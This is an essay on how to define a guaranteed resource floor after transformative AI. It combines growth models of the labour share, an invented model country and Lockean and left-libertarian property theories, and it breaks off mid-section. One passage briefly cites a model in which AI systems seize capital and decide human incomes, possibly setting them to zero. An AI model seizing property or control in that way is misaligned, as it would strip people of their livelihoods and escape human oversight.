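# Defining a resource floor for everyone after transformative AI

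## What a resource floor is and what advanced AI changes

A resource floor is a guaranteed minimum of resources for each entitled person, whatever they own or earn. The resources may be money, housing, medical care, company shares or computing time. People qualify whether or not they work or have worked. Many welfare states have partial versions, such as basic pensions and income support, though these usually require recipients to show need or willingness to take a job.

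Interest in a fuller resource floor has grown with the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work, so that production no longer needs human labour. Most people now live on wages, their own or a household member's. If wages shrink to a minor source of income, a floor that used to support a minority becomes the main income of a large part of the population, and small differences in how it is defined matter a great deal.

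### What a floor is not

A resource floor differs from equality because it sets a minimum for everyone without limiting the gap between people. If one person has $10,000 a year, another has $1 million, and the floor is $30,000, the poorer person needs another $20,000 to reach it. The gap between them would still be nearly $1 million. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, make a related point about universal basic income, a regular unconditional cash payment to every individual. Adding the same sum to every income does not change the variance of incomes, a standard measure of spread. Other measures, such as the Gini coefficient, change slightly. Whether inequality falls much depends on who pays for the transfer.

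A cap on wealth is separate from a resource floor because it limits only how much the richest people can own. A country could forbid fortunes above $10 million and still let people go hungry, or guarantee everyone a comfortable living while a few people own most of its industry. Some people may want a cap because they expect very rich owners to lobby against the floor, but that is a claim about politics and needs its own evidence.

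Insurance against job loss is closer to a floor, and easier to mistake for one. It pays people who had a wage and lost it, usually in proportion to that wage and for a limited time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of a similar transfer for the United States. In its most extreme scenario for 2030, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep the income of office and professional workers at the level it would have reached without AI. Because such a transfer compensates people for lost income, it would give nothing to someone who was already poor and outside the labour market, or to a child born after full automation, who would never have a wage to insure.

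### Wages as a claim on output

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of capital. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) includes wages, benefits in kind, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's income that comes from their own work in the labour share. The US labour share is about 60%, which Korinek and colleagues use as their starting value.

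Wages matter so much because they are spread so widely. Everyone has exactly one brain, as Growiec and colleagues put it, and nobody can stockpile or inherit labour, whereas capital can accumulate across generations. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. For them, a job is almost the only claim on output that does not depend on relatives or the state.

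That claim has held up because labour and capital need each other. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, and workers' labour becomes more valuable as hammers become plentiful. Owners who accumulate capital therefore also push up wages. But labour's share of income has been less steady than textbooks long assumed. The economist Brent Neiman, looking back in 2026 on earlier research, reports labour shares well below their historical values in the United States and most other places studied, with the largest declines generally where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest.

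A falling labour share does not necessarily mean falling wages. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so wages rise when output per worker grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the fall in the labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030, while output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Labour income is then 0.45 × 1.32, or about 0.60, of the output expected without AI. Workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital collect the whole gain. The scenario leaves out robotics and stops at 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to it, and they describe AI's effects on the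 labour market so far as relatively muted.

### When machines can replace labour

Growiec and colleagues look past 2030, to the limits toward which income shares move as AI improves. Their model specifies the technology and deliberately leaves people's preferences and the structure of markets open. Output *Y* comes from physical capital *K*, human cognitive work *H* and AI software *AI*:

$$Y = F(K,\; G(H, AI))$$

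People and software supply instructions, and physical capital carries them out. Physical capital includes buildings and ordinary equipment as well as chips and robots. Instructions and physical capital are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. The scenarios differ in the inner function *G*, which describes whether software helps human thinkers or can replace them.

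| What AI does | Capital share tends to | Labour share tends to | AI software share tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves as a tool for people | a constant between 0 and 1 | the remainder | 0 |
| Performs some essential tasks alone | a constant between 0 and 1 | the remainder | 0 |
| Performs all essential tasks alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The argument throughout is that income goes to whichever necessary input is scarce. Trammell illustrates this with the owners of oases in a desert. If they all dig until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less from it. As long as AI is only a tool, human thinking is scarce and software is abundant. Software's share of income may rise for a while, but it eventually dwindles, and people keep their share.

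Partial automation leads to the same end point, though less obviously. Workers leave the tasks AI takes over and crowd into those it cannot do. Because both kinds of task are essential and the automated ones become cheaper, spending shifts toward work that still needs a person. Output can rise much further than in the tool scenario, and inequality can stay high for longer along the way, but labour still keeps a share of income.

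Once software can do every essential task, human work provides a vanishing fraction of the instructions used in production. Software can also spread almost at once to whatever hardware exists, so the stock of machines then limits growth, and nearly all income goes to the people who own them. AI companies might do extremely well before hardware becomes the bottleneck.

The result requires human work to be replaceable in every essential task and hardware to stay scarce relative to software. If hardware and software grew at the same pace, the owners of software would keep a constant share. The paper's baseline assumption that capital and cognitive input grow at equal rates in the long run is hard to reconcile with a capital share of exactly 1. The difference hardly matters to someone who owns neither hardware nor software. The result also requires AI systems to respect human property rights.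 Growiec and colleagues also consider economies in which AI systems own capital or seize it. If they seize it, they decide human incomes, which could be zero.

Even granting all this, the model determines shares of income but not the level of wages. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, finds that fully automating production robustly lowers the labour share, but that wages could rise or fall because they are the product of rapidly growing output and a sharply falling share. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) summarises Matthew Barnett's reasons for expecting wages to fall. A large supply of artificial workers could make capital the limiting factor and drive down the return to further labour. Fixed inputs such as land could absorb a growing part of output. And people cannot work for less than the cost of their food, a limit machines do not have.

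Drago and Laine's own argument is about power. They say states and firms have invested in ordinary people partly because they needed their work, and they compare a state that no longer needs it to one living on oil revenue, which has little reason to look after its citizens. This seems a plausible reason to care about the word "guaranteed" in the definition of a floor, because a payment that depends on the goodwill of whoever owns the machines is weaker than an entitlement.

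### The case for a lasting labour share

Several economists expect human bottlenecks to last a long time. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models every task as a "weak link", so unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total production finite because the remaining tasks limit it. If automation follows its historical patterns, annual growth in the model reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, and only once the last weak links are automated. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will not come until the vast majority of weak links are automated.

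This view is largely compatible with the Growiec model and expects the outcome in its second row. According to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the disagreement comes down to one parameter, because more AI lowers the labour share if and only if AI and labour are gross substitutes, meaning that cheaper AI draws spending away from workers. New kinds of human work could also keep the labour share higher. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), it settles at about 40% if no new tasks for people appear, and at about 60% if new tasks fully offset the automated ones.

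A different argument applies even under full automation. People may want some things because a human provides them, such as a concert or a football match. If human performers stay scarce while everything else becomes abundant, spending could shift toward them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) treats this possibility as serious but doubtful, for three reasons. Other things, such as natural resources and beaches, will also stay scarce; an hour at a human concert is an hour not spent on some better machine-made entertainment; and inventors keep finding new products for capital to make. The essay concludes that a taste for human work will probably slow the decline of the labour share but not reverse it. It adds that the labour share could stay above zero only because of a few star entertainers, which would not help anyone else.

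Nobody has settled which of these scenarios is right, but it should be possible to define a floor before anyone does. Few people may ever need the floor if workers still receive 40% of a much larger output, but most people without capital will need it if workers receive almost nothing.

### The model country

An invented country, called the model country, illustrates the second possibility. Its figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not forecasts. It has 100 million people before and after transformative AI arrives, and its annual output rises from $6 trillion to $60 trillion.

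| Model country (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output per head | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Wage income per head | $36,000 | $30,000 |
| Capital share, including resource rent | 40% | 95% |
| Owners' income per head of population | $24,000 | $570,000 |
| Resource rent as a share of output | 5% | 20% |
| Resource rent per head of population | $3,000 | $120,000 |

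Output per head is total output divided by 100 million. Wage income per head is that figure times the labour share, so it falls from $36,000 (60% of $60,000) to $30,000 (5% of $600,000). Average wage income falls by a sixth even though the country becomes ten times richer, because the labour share shrinks twelvefold while output grows only tenfold. These averages cover the whole population, including children and pensioners, so a typical full-time worker earns more.

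Resource rent is the income from land and other natural resources beyond the cost of the work and capital applied to them. It has its own rows because some theories of what people owe one another treat land differently from machines. The Growiec model contains no land, so the rise to 20% is an extra assumption.

The result is sensitive to the labour share. If that share had stopped at 6% instead of 5%, wage income per head would still be $36,000, and at 40% it would be $240,000. The model country is therefore a hard case, though not an absurd one. Price changes complicate the result further, because goods become ten times cheaper and housing ten times more expensive. An income of $30,000 then buys as many goods as $300,000 did before, but only as much housing as $3,000 did.

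The way people get a share of output has indisputably changed. Ruan (2026) writes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that wages may cease to be a reliable mechanism for distributing claims on production. Here wages distribute only 5% of output, so someone with an average wage and no property receives 5% of output per head, down from 60%. There is plenty of output to pay for a floor, but a treasury can't work out what to pay from "everyone gets a minimum" alone. A usable definition has to answer six questions, and the earlier answers constrain the later ones.

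1. Justification: why does anyone owe the floor? Compensation for what people have lost, co-ownership of the earth and a duty to see that everyone has enough are different reasons, and they need not support the same sum.
2. Shared pool: which resources or income pay for it? Resource rent alone comes to $12 trillion a year in the model country, and all income from ownership to $57 trillion.
3. Form: do people receive cash, services, computing power, or an income-yielding asset of their own, the arrangement known as universal basic capital?
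4. Level: how much is the minimum, and does the measure count dollars, goods or what a person is able to do with them?
5. Indexing: by what rule does the floor change when prices, wages, output or capital income change? A sum fixed in dollars before the transition would mean something quite different after it.
6. Entitled individuals: who counts? Newborn children and migrants raise the question at once, and so might digital minds, computer-based systems that have, or may have, interests that matter morally.

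## The Lockean proviso: what owners must leave for others

One possible justification for a resource floor is that property owners owe something to everyone else. When someone fences off a field or claims a mine, other people lose the freedom to use it and may deserve something in return. Owners receive 95% of income in the model country after the transition, so payments they owed could fund almost any floor. The argument may also persuade people who reject other arguments for a floor, since many of its defenders are libertarians, who believe in strong rights over one's own person and property and oppose most redistribution.

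The Lockean proviso, which goes back to John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689), is the condition that whoever takes unowned resources must leave "enough and as good" for others. Philosophers have read this condition in very different ways, and the resource floors their readings imply range from nothing to a secure, independent living.

### Locke's argument

Locke wanted to explain how private property could arise without everyone's permission. He assumed that God had given the earth to humankind in common, but people who needed universal consent before eating an acorn would starve in the midst of plenty. In section 27, he argues that people can acquire things through work, because each person owns their own body and therefore its labour. Someone who gathers acorns or ploughs a field mixes this labour with something from nature, and nobody else then has a right to the result, "at least where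 there is enough, and as good, left in common for others".

Locke argues in section 33 that this harms nobody, because a person who leaves as much as another can use "does as good as take nothing at all". Nobody feels injured when a neighbour takes a long drink from a river, because a whole river of the same water remains. Locke thinks the same is true of land where there is enough of it.

Taken literally, the proviso is very demanding. Widerquist (2010), in *Lockean Theories of Property*, points out that only abundant goods, such as air and salt water, can satisfy it. Unowned resources in space might qualify for anyone able to reach them, but farmland and city plots do not. Locke concedes that in a populated country like England, enclosing part of a common leaves the other commoners with land that is less good for them than the whole common was.

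Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, discusses an argument that once no land is left to take, the proviso invalidates every earlier claim to land. The argument "zips back" from the latest owner to the earliest. Suppose a newcomer finds no land left. The last person to take a plot then failed to leave enough and as good for others, so they had no right to take it. But this means that the next-to-last person had already left nothing that anyone could rightfully take, and so broke the condition too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier owner, back to the first.

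Most modern readings avoid this problem by allowing owners to leave something other than land, an idea that comes from Locke himself. He estimates that ten cultivated acres yield as much as a hundred wild ones, so a farmer who lives off ten enclosed acres in effect gives ninety back to humankind. He also says that a king in America, with plenty of uncultivated land, is worse fed, housed and clothed than a day labourer in England. People can therefore lose access to land and still be better off, though the labourer's advantage depends on someone paying for his work.

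Locke could also treat land as almost worthless, because he credited labour with nine tenths of the value of useful products, and in most cases ninety-nine hundredths. As Widerquist notes, many later writers have replied that mixing labour with a thing can justify owning only the value the labour adds. This reply matters much more in the model country, where resource rent makes up 20% of output after the transition, than it would if nature contributed only one per cent.

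### Did Locke intend a condition at all?

The words "at least" make it harder to read the proviso as a requirement. If Locke had meant it as one, he could have written that property arises only where enough remains. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose view Widerquist reports, concludes that Locke was not stating a requirement. On this reading, an appropriation is legitimate if it leaves enough for others, but other appropriations may be legitimate too. Or the phrase may describe what happens in a sparsely populated world when people obey Locke's separate rule against taking more than one can use before it spoils.

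Matthew Kramer replies with the example of a hunter who shoots a rhinoceros and leaves enough for everybody else who wants to shoot one. People who hold the animals sacred and want none shot still have a complaint, even though the hunter has left them enough and as good to take, so leaving enough cannot guarantee legitimacy by itself. Widerquist adds that Locke keeps using words such as "injury" and "prejudice" around the phrase "enough and as good", as though he needs it to show that owners wrong nobody. This seems the stronger reading of the text, although even Waldron accepts that there is a problem when too little remains for others.

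Even without the proviso, Locke's principle of charity supports a smaller floor. In *Eric Mack's Response to Peter Vallentyne*, Mack quotes the *First Treatise*, where Locke writes that charity gives everyone a "Title" to as much of another's plenty as will keep them from extreme want, if they have no other means to subsist. According to Widerquist, Waldron thinks the *Second Treatise* relies heavily on this principle. The principle covers only bare survival, and it may not be enforceable. Mack points to a letter in which Locke calls uncharitable conduct a sin that magistrates may not punish, because it violates nobody's rights. A government that based its floor on charity alone would first have to justify collecting the money for it.

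### Nozick's low baseline

Nozick keeps the proviso but weakens it. In his version, taking an unowned thing does not create a permanent property right if it worsens the position of people who can no longer use the thing freely, unless the taker compensates them. Losing the chance to become an owner does not count as being made worse off.

To determine whether someone's property has made a person worse off, this test must compare that person's actual position with a baseline situation. Varden (2010), in *Lockean Freedom and the Proviso's Appeal to Scientific Knowledge*, observes that Nozick himself asks what the baseline should be ("no worse off than they would be how?") and leaves the question for further investigation. Nozick mostly compares life under private property with life in a world where everyone may use natural resources and nobody owns them.

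Under Nozick's test, a person may not take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like. The same limit applies to someone who owned one waterhole among many if all the others dry up. That owner did nothing wrong, but Nozick says every title carries a "historical shadow" of the proviso, which restricts what owners may do if circumstances change. For the same reason, the owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

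By contrast, a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell except on their own terms, even if patients will die without it. The patients have lost nothing they would otherwise have had, since the chemicals are still there for anyone to use. Nozick therefore looks at how a person came to control a necessity, not just at how badly others need it. He allows that somebody else might have made the same discovery later, and suggests time limits on patents as a rough way to reflect this.

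The resulting floor is very low. Nozick himself says the baseline is so poor compared with a productive private economy that the proviso matters only in catastrophes and desert-island cases. The French socialist Charles Fourier wanted a guaranteed minimum for everyone as compensation for lost freedoms to gather food, pasture animals and hunt. Nozick replies that only people for whom civilisation has been a net loss could claim this compensation.

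In the model country, assume that life without private property is worth $2,000 a year at prices after the transition. This figure is as invented as the others. If *B* is the baseline and *y* is what a person actually has to live on, owners owe that person

$$c = \max(0,\; B - y)$$

Someone on the average wage of $30,000 has fifteen times the $2,000 baseline, so owners owe them nothing. Someone with no income has a claim to $2,000, and someone with $1,200 has a claim to $800. Even if all 100 million inhabitants had no income, owners would owe $200 billion in total, a third of one per cent of output.

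The $2,000 has to cover housing, because a person in a world without owners would have somewhere to sleep without paying rent. Housing costs ten times as much after the transition, so an official who counted only the cost of a hunter-gatherer's food and firewood would set the sum too low.

A larger uncertainty is how much technology to include in the baseline. Widerquist distinguishes between what people could have taken from nature before modern technology and what they could take and use now. Someone with free access to land and today's knowledge might live far better than a hunter-gatherer. The low floor therefore depends on a baseline that Nozick never fully defends.

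### Cohen's other alternatives

In his account of how property begins, Nozick compares private property with a world in which nobody owns anything. G. A. Cohen objects in *Nozick on Appropriation* that this comparison leaves out two alternatives: somebody else might have taken the resource, or everyone might have owned it together. The objection is part of Cohen's argument that even if people fully own themselves, it does not follow that a few of them may own most of the world.

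Suppose Ana and Ben each get $2,000 a year from land that anyone may use. Ana encloses all of it, organises the work better, and hires Ben for $2,100 a year. After paying him, she keeps $12,000. Ben is $100 better off than before, so Nozick's test permits the enclosure. But if Ben had enclosed the land first and organised it equally well, he would have $12,000 and Ana would have $2,100. If they had owned it jointly and split the same output evenly, each would have $7,050. Ben is far worse off than in either of these cases, and the only difference between him and Ana is that she enclosed the land first.

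Widerquist reports a similar argument from Michael Otsuka, who thinks the proviso must take account of everything non-owners might have done with the resources, including setting up a system that shares the advantages more equally.

Cohen acknowledges a problem with joint ownership. If Ben needs Ana's agreement before he can use any land, his self-ownership is only formal, because he can do almost nothing without her consent. Cohen replies that a worker without property under capitalism is in the same position. *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, Initial Acquisition*, a libertarian response, argues that this happens under capitalism only in the peculiar case where one person owns everything, whereas it always happens under joint ownership. That argument is reasonable for an economy with many employers but weaker for one in which no owner needs workers, because a person with nothing to sell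 depends on the owners' consent however many owners there are.

The same article accepts Cohen's claim that Nozick's proviso is impossible to satisfy, then defends Jan Narveson's view that property needs no proviso. On this view, people have no prior right to resources, so those who find everything taken have lost nothing that was theirs, and the floor is zero. Critics reply, as Widerquist explains, that taking a resource interferes with anyone who could have used it, whether or not they had a right to own it. Cohen's objection is a strong reason to doubt Nozick's baseline, but it does not force a libertarian to adopt a more generous one.

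### Schmidtz's reply

David Schmidtz defends appropriation by denying that early owners left less for everyone else. According to Widerquist, he develops Locke's point about the ninety acres and connects it with the tragedy of the commons. People overuse a resource open to all because each user gets the whole benefit of taking more and bears only part of the damage. A pasture left in common may be bare by the time latecomers arrive. If someone owns and looks after it, latecomers find more food and more goods to trade for. Leaving enough and as good for others may therefore require taking land out of common use.

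This is a good answer to anyone who thinks resources should have stayed unowned. It is less effective against Cohen, because Ben would also have looked after the land, and joint owners might have too. Widerquist similarly argues that governments can prevent overuse without handing a resource to private owners. He also notes that the proviso protects each person, so it is not enough for people to be better off on average. Some people today may live worse than some people did before agriculture.

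Automation can make goods plentiful and still leave people with no wage, property or benefactor unable to buy them. The model country's output per head rises tenfold, which is the kind of growth Schmidtz has in mind. But latecomers have usually gained access to the larger supply of goods by selling their work, and wages now distribute only 5% of output.

### Readings that lead to a larger floor

A. John Simmons starts from the idea that everyone has a right to a fair share of the world's resources, though not to any particular piece. Varden (2012), in *The Lockean 'Enough-and-as-Good' Proviso*, describes how Simmons adapts this to scarcity. In his view, existing owners need not give newcomers land, but they must leave them "the opportunity of a living", which means material well-being no lower than before the appropriation and enough independence to run their own lives. Some other readers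 of Locke take "enough and as good" to mean an equal share for everyone.

Because it requires independence, this reading differs from Nozick's even for people who are fairly well paid. Widerquist notes that workers can have a high standard of living and still depend on their employers, in which case they lack the independence Simmons thinks owners must leave them. A person in the model country who earns $30,000 only as long as one rich family allows it might therefore have a claim. Simmons gives no figure, and admits that the practical problems of calculating one may be "enormous, if not insuperable". Varden thinks the problem is more than practical, because reasonable people disagree about what self-government requires even when they agree on all the facts. She also objects that his view of land leaves newcomers with nowhere to live if owners may exclude them from every plot.

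Mack instead argues for a richer idea of self-ownership in *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (1995). According to *The self-ownership proviso* (2018), a critique, this means owners may not use their property in ways that severely negate other people's ability to interact with the world. People can do little with their skills and energy if there is nothing they may touch. In *The Natural Right of Property* (2010), Mack adds that everyone has an original right not to be precluded from making external things their own.

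The baseline here is a person's ability to use their own powers, and anyone whom owners have severely disabled in this sense has a claim. They can demand access to things they may use or acquire. This could mean a plot of land, an open market or some money to trade with, but it does not obviously include a comfortable income. Rodgers (2021), in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*, doubts that Mack can avoid a comparison with the natural world, as Mack hopes to. It does seem hard to say that property has disabled someone without some idea of what they could have done in its absence. The 2018 critique argues that self-ownership cannot justify the proviso. *Self-Ownership*, a defence of Cohen, points out that a system of collective property could also satisfy the proviso, so it does not favour private owners.

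Fabian Wendt comes closest to defending a resource floor as such. In *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he defends private property on the grounds that people pursue projects, and almost all projects need resources one can count on. But people without sufficient resources cannot pursue projects either, so anyone who defends property on these grounds should also want everyone to have enough. In *The Project Pursuit Argument for Self-Ownership and Private Property*, Wendt (2022) treats property as a convention that can be justified only if everyone has enough under it.

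Wendt's proviso applies to the whole practice of property, not to single acts of taking, so it does not matter whether people get what they need by trade, as a gift or by claiming something unowned. He mentions a guaranteed basic income as one way to meet the proviso, though he leaves open whether a society without a state could meet it. He also says the practice has to secure enough for everyone only if it can do so without defeating the purpose of having property. This condition might excuse a poor country, but it would be hard to invoke in the model country, where giving every inhabitant $30,000 would cost $3 trillion, or 5% of output.

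Critics have attacked the argument from both sides. *Why the Sufficiency Proviso Is Not Enough* (2024) contends that the appeal to project pursuit is incompatible with stopping at a threshold. More resources make more projects possible, so it is unclear why a person's claims should end once they have enough. *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* argues that the case for the proviso fails as it stands, because a libertarian could agree that projects matter and conclude only that people must not interfere with them. Wendt needs a further reason why caring about project pursuers creates a duty to provide them with resources.

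The table applies each view to two people in the model country, neither of whom owns anything.

| View | What the person's position is compared with | Claim of someone earning $30,000 | Claim of someone with no income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narveson: no proviso | Nothing | None | None |
| Waldron: charity without the proviso | Extreme want | None | Survival, perhaps unenforceable |
| Nozick | Life without private property | None | $2,000 |
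| Simmons | An independent living | Possible, if they depend on an employer | An independent living; no figure |
| Mack | Ability to use one's own powers | Probably none | Access to usable resources; no figure |
| Wendt | Enough to pursue projects | Possible, if housing costs leave too little | Enough to pursue projects; no figure |

Only Nozick's view yields a number for the floor, because the example assumes a number for his baseline. The more generous readings establish what the floor is for, but an official would still have to work out the amount from a theory of what people need.

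### When nobody buys labour

Suppose a translator who used to earn $36,000 loses every client to an AI system, has no savings and can find no other work. Her loss does not mean that the system's owner has breached the proviso, because Nozick explicitly excludes losses from competition. If someone acquires materials, makes what another person is selling and competes with them, the seller's loss does not count. The company competes with the translator in this way by selling a substitute for her labour.

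Being shut out of natural resources does count. The translator needs an owner's permission to farm, fish or build a hut, all of which she could do freely in a world without owners. While people would pay for her work, her wages more than made up for that loss. Now that they won't, she falls below the baseline. On Nozick's reading, she can claim $2,000 of her lost income, but nobody has to replace the other $34,000, which she lost to competition.

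Displacement therefore triggers the claim but does not justify it. In the waterhole case, too, an innocent change in circumstances turns an acceptable holding into one that leaves others in need. Someone who had never worked would have the same claim as the translator, so the proviso is a better basis for a universal floor than insurance against job loss, even though the amount it guarantees is tiny.

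AI developers could object that, like the medical researcher, they made something new, and people who never had it are no worse off if they cannot use it. This seems right for software made from materials that remain available to everybody, but much less convincing for data centres, mines and power plants, which occupy land and use up scarce materials. The claim under the proviso is strongest against whoever controls natural resources, and a software company that controls few of them may owe little. Owners might also appeal to Nozick's exception for a waterhole that stayed full because its owner took special precautions. That could protect the value they added, but it would not explain how they came to own the land.

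Nozick believed that a free market would never breach the proviso in practice, and he called this an empirical claim. It was a reasonable guess about economies in which almost every healthy adult could sell some work, but the evidence for it does not apply to an economy that has no use for their work. Widerquist reports that Mack has defended the view that competition among employers gives workers enough freedom even if they own no resources. That defence also does not apply if no employers are competing for workers, and Mack's own proviso might then require owners to provide some other way for them to use and acquire things.

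In *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, Nye (2020) applies the proviso to workers displaced by AI. He imagines five shipwrecked people swimming towards an island. Bill lands first, claims all of it, and lets the others ashore only if they agree to become his slaves or give up their organs. Nye concludes that if owners' holdings trace back to an acquisition that left others without the means to escape destitution, the owners must help those people escape it when they can easily do so. He infers that the high earners who have gained most from AI owe support to workers threatened with destitution.

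The island case is persuasive, but it concerns land that the swimmers need to survive. A high salary at an AI company may be only remotely connected to anyone acquiring such a resource. Nye's separate argument avoids this problem. Most property has passed through force or fraud at some point, and many poor workers would be better off if it had not, so they may have a claim to compensation for past injustice. This would support a larger payment than Nozick's baseline does, though no one can trace most of the thefts.

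### Which owner has to pay

If the translator does have a claim to $2,000, somebody has to pay it, and it is hard to work out who under the Lockean theories. Varden presses this point as an internal critique, judging the theories by their own standard. Lockeans want rules that bind everyone equally, so that no one is subject to another person's arbitrary will. They also think individuals could apply and enforce these rules without a state.

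Varden argues against Nozick that each owner owes the duty to each newcomer, so an owner cannot discharge it by pointing to the benefits of the market as a whole. If one rich and generous person supported or employed every newcomer, that would not show that the other landowners had taken only what they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* similarly objects that Nozick judges property by individual acts, yet sometimes defends it by comparing whole systems. Varden adds that owners choose what to offer as compensation, while newcomers have only their labour to bargain with. Full automation would remove that bargaining power.

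Trade makes the duty even harder to assign. In Varden's example, two people divide 30 units of land equally, and each needs 5 units to survive. The first trades 8 units to the second for wine, drinks it, and is left with 7 units. A newcomer then arrives with a right to 10 units. The first owner can spare only 2, so the second would have to give up the other 8, which she earned through her own work. It seems unfair either to take those 8 units from her or to deny them to the newcomer.

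These problems are serious for anyone who wants to do without a state, but less so for a government designing a floor, because it can tax all owners by a common rule and pay every claimant from the proceeds. Wendt's version suits this arrangement best, since it is a standard for the practice of property as a whole. But under this arrangement the floor no longer follows from a private debt between two people, and its size depends on a public decision that some owners will dispute.

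Even a government would have to keep revising what owners owe. Varden imagines a geologist who discovers oil under a farmer's land. The discovery makes the land worth far more, though the farmer has done nothing, and a share that used to be fair may now be much too large. Varden concludes that scientists could upset everyone's property rights simply by choosing what to study. The same thing happens across the model country, where resource rent rises from $3,000 to $120,000 per head. An owner who left others enough before the transition may hold far more than a fair share after it, even without acquiring more land.

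## Equal shares of natural resources

Left-libertarianism is the view that each person fully owns themselves, while natural resources belong to everyone in some equal way. People may keep what they earn by their own effort and skill, but anyone who holds more than their share of natural resources must pay those who hold less. The payment rises with the value of the resources, so a farmer owes more after a geologist finds oil under the farm. In the model country, these payments could become very large.

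### Paine's national fund

Thomas Paine drew up a full budget for payments of this kind in *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet he wrote in the winter of 1795–96. His baseline was that nobody born into a civilised country should be worse off than if they had been born before civilisation began. He thought millions of Europeans were worse off than Native Americans who lived by hunting. Europeans could not return to hunting, because a hunter needs about ten times as much land as a farmer, so Paine looked for a way to compensate them.

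Paine argues that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. Farmers then improved the land, and they own the improvements. But nobody can separate the improvements from the soil, so farmers came to own both, and everyone else lost an inheritance. He concludes that landowners owe the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself but may keep the value that cultivation has added.

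A baseline test like Nozick's would compensate only people who had fallen below the baseline. But if everyone is an heir to the earth, everyone has lost something, so Paine would pay rich and poor alike. Each person would receive £15 at 21 and £10 a year for life from age 50.

To raise the money, Paine proposes a tax on estates. He uses a government estimate that all property in England is worth £1,300 million and assumes that it passes to new owners about once every thirty years, so £43.3 million changes hands through death each year. He would tax a tenth of this as nature's share, and another tenth for society where there are no direct heirs.

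| Paine's annual budget for England | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income: 10% of £30 million left to sons and daughters | £3,000,000 |
| Income: 20% of £13.3 million left to others | £2,666,666 |
| Spending: £10 each for 400,000 people aged 50 and over | £4,000,000 |
| Spending: £15 each for 90,000 people reaching 21 | £1,350,000 |
| Remainder, for blind and lame people under 50 | £316,666 |

The remainder would support about 32,000 disabled people at £10 a year each. A healthy person of thirty would receive nothing. Paine expected a young couple to spend their £30 on a cow and some tools and then live by their work. His plan therefore leaves a gap of almost thirty years during which people in an economy without jobs would need a floor.

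Paine also taxes all property, although the ground-rent argument covers only land. His separate reason is that a person alone on an island could never become rich, so people who accumulate wealth owe part of it to the society that made it possible. That reason would justify taxing far more than nature's share, and Paine offers little support for stopping at a tenth. He says that cultivation multiplied the value of land by ten, which would leave a tenth for nature, but he never shows that the same fraction applies to other property, such as ships or furniture.

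### George's land tax in the model country

Henry George, the American reformer who wrote *Progress and Poverty* (1879), proposed a "single tax" that would take only the rent of land and leave wages and buildings untaxed. The owner of an empty plot would pay as much as the owner of an identical plot with a hotel on it. Barbara Fried's *Left-Libertarianism* (2004) describes a modern version in which the government divides the revenue equally among all citizens.

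The equal share *s* depends on total output *Y*, the population *N* and the fraction *r* of output that consists of resource rent:

$$s = \frac{r\,Y}{N}$$

In the model country, the equal share is the resource rent per person, so it rises from $3,000 to $120,000. It grows fortyfold because output grows tenfold and the rent fraction grows fourfold.

If the rent fraction stays at 5% instead, total rent is $3 trillion and each person receives $30,000.

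| Model country (invented figures) | Before | After, rent at 5% | After, rent at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per head | $3,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Goods it buys, at prices before the transition | $3,000 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Housing it buys, at prices before the transition | $3,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Share plus average wage | $39,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |

If land rent is 5% of output, someone who spent their whole share on housing could afford no more housing than before, even though the country is ten times richer. If land rent is 20%, they could afford four times as much. Even then, owners of machines and other produced capital would keep three quarters of output, because a land tax does not apply to income from that capital.

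The figures also assume that landowners receive no compensation for the new tax. Fried thinks that a land tax with compensation for existing owners would probably change little in countries like the United States. In the model country, the effect of compensation depends on its timing. If the government buys out landowners before the transition, it owes them a permanent annual income of $3,000 per head of population, which leaves $117,000 per head to share each year afterwards. If it waits and then pays for the full value of the larger rent, it has nothing left to share. Buying early saves money only if landowners have not foreseen the rise in rent, since they would otherwise demand a price that included it.

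### The two principles

Left-libertarians add to George's tax a theory of why land differs from labour. In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka define full self-ownership as the kind of control over oneself that an owner can have over a thing. Under this definition, nobody may use another person's body without permission, and people may hire out their labour or give it away. They define natural resources as things that have no moral standing and that no human has transformed. Land, seas, air and minerals in their original state count as natural resources, but chairs, buildings and cleared farmland do not.

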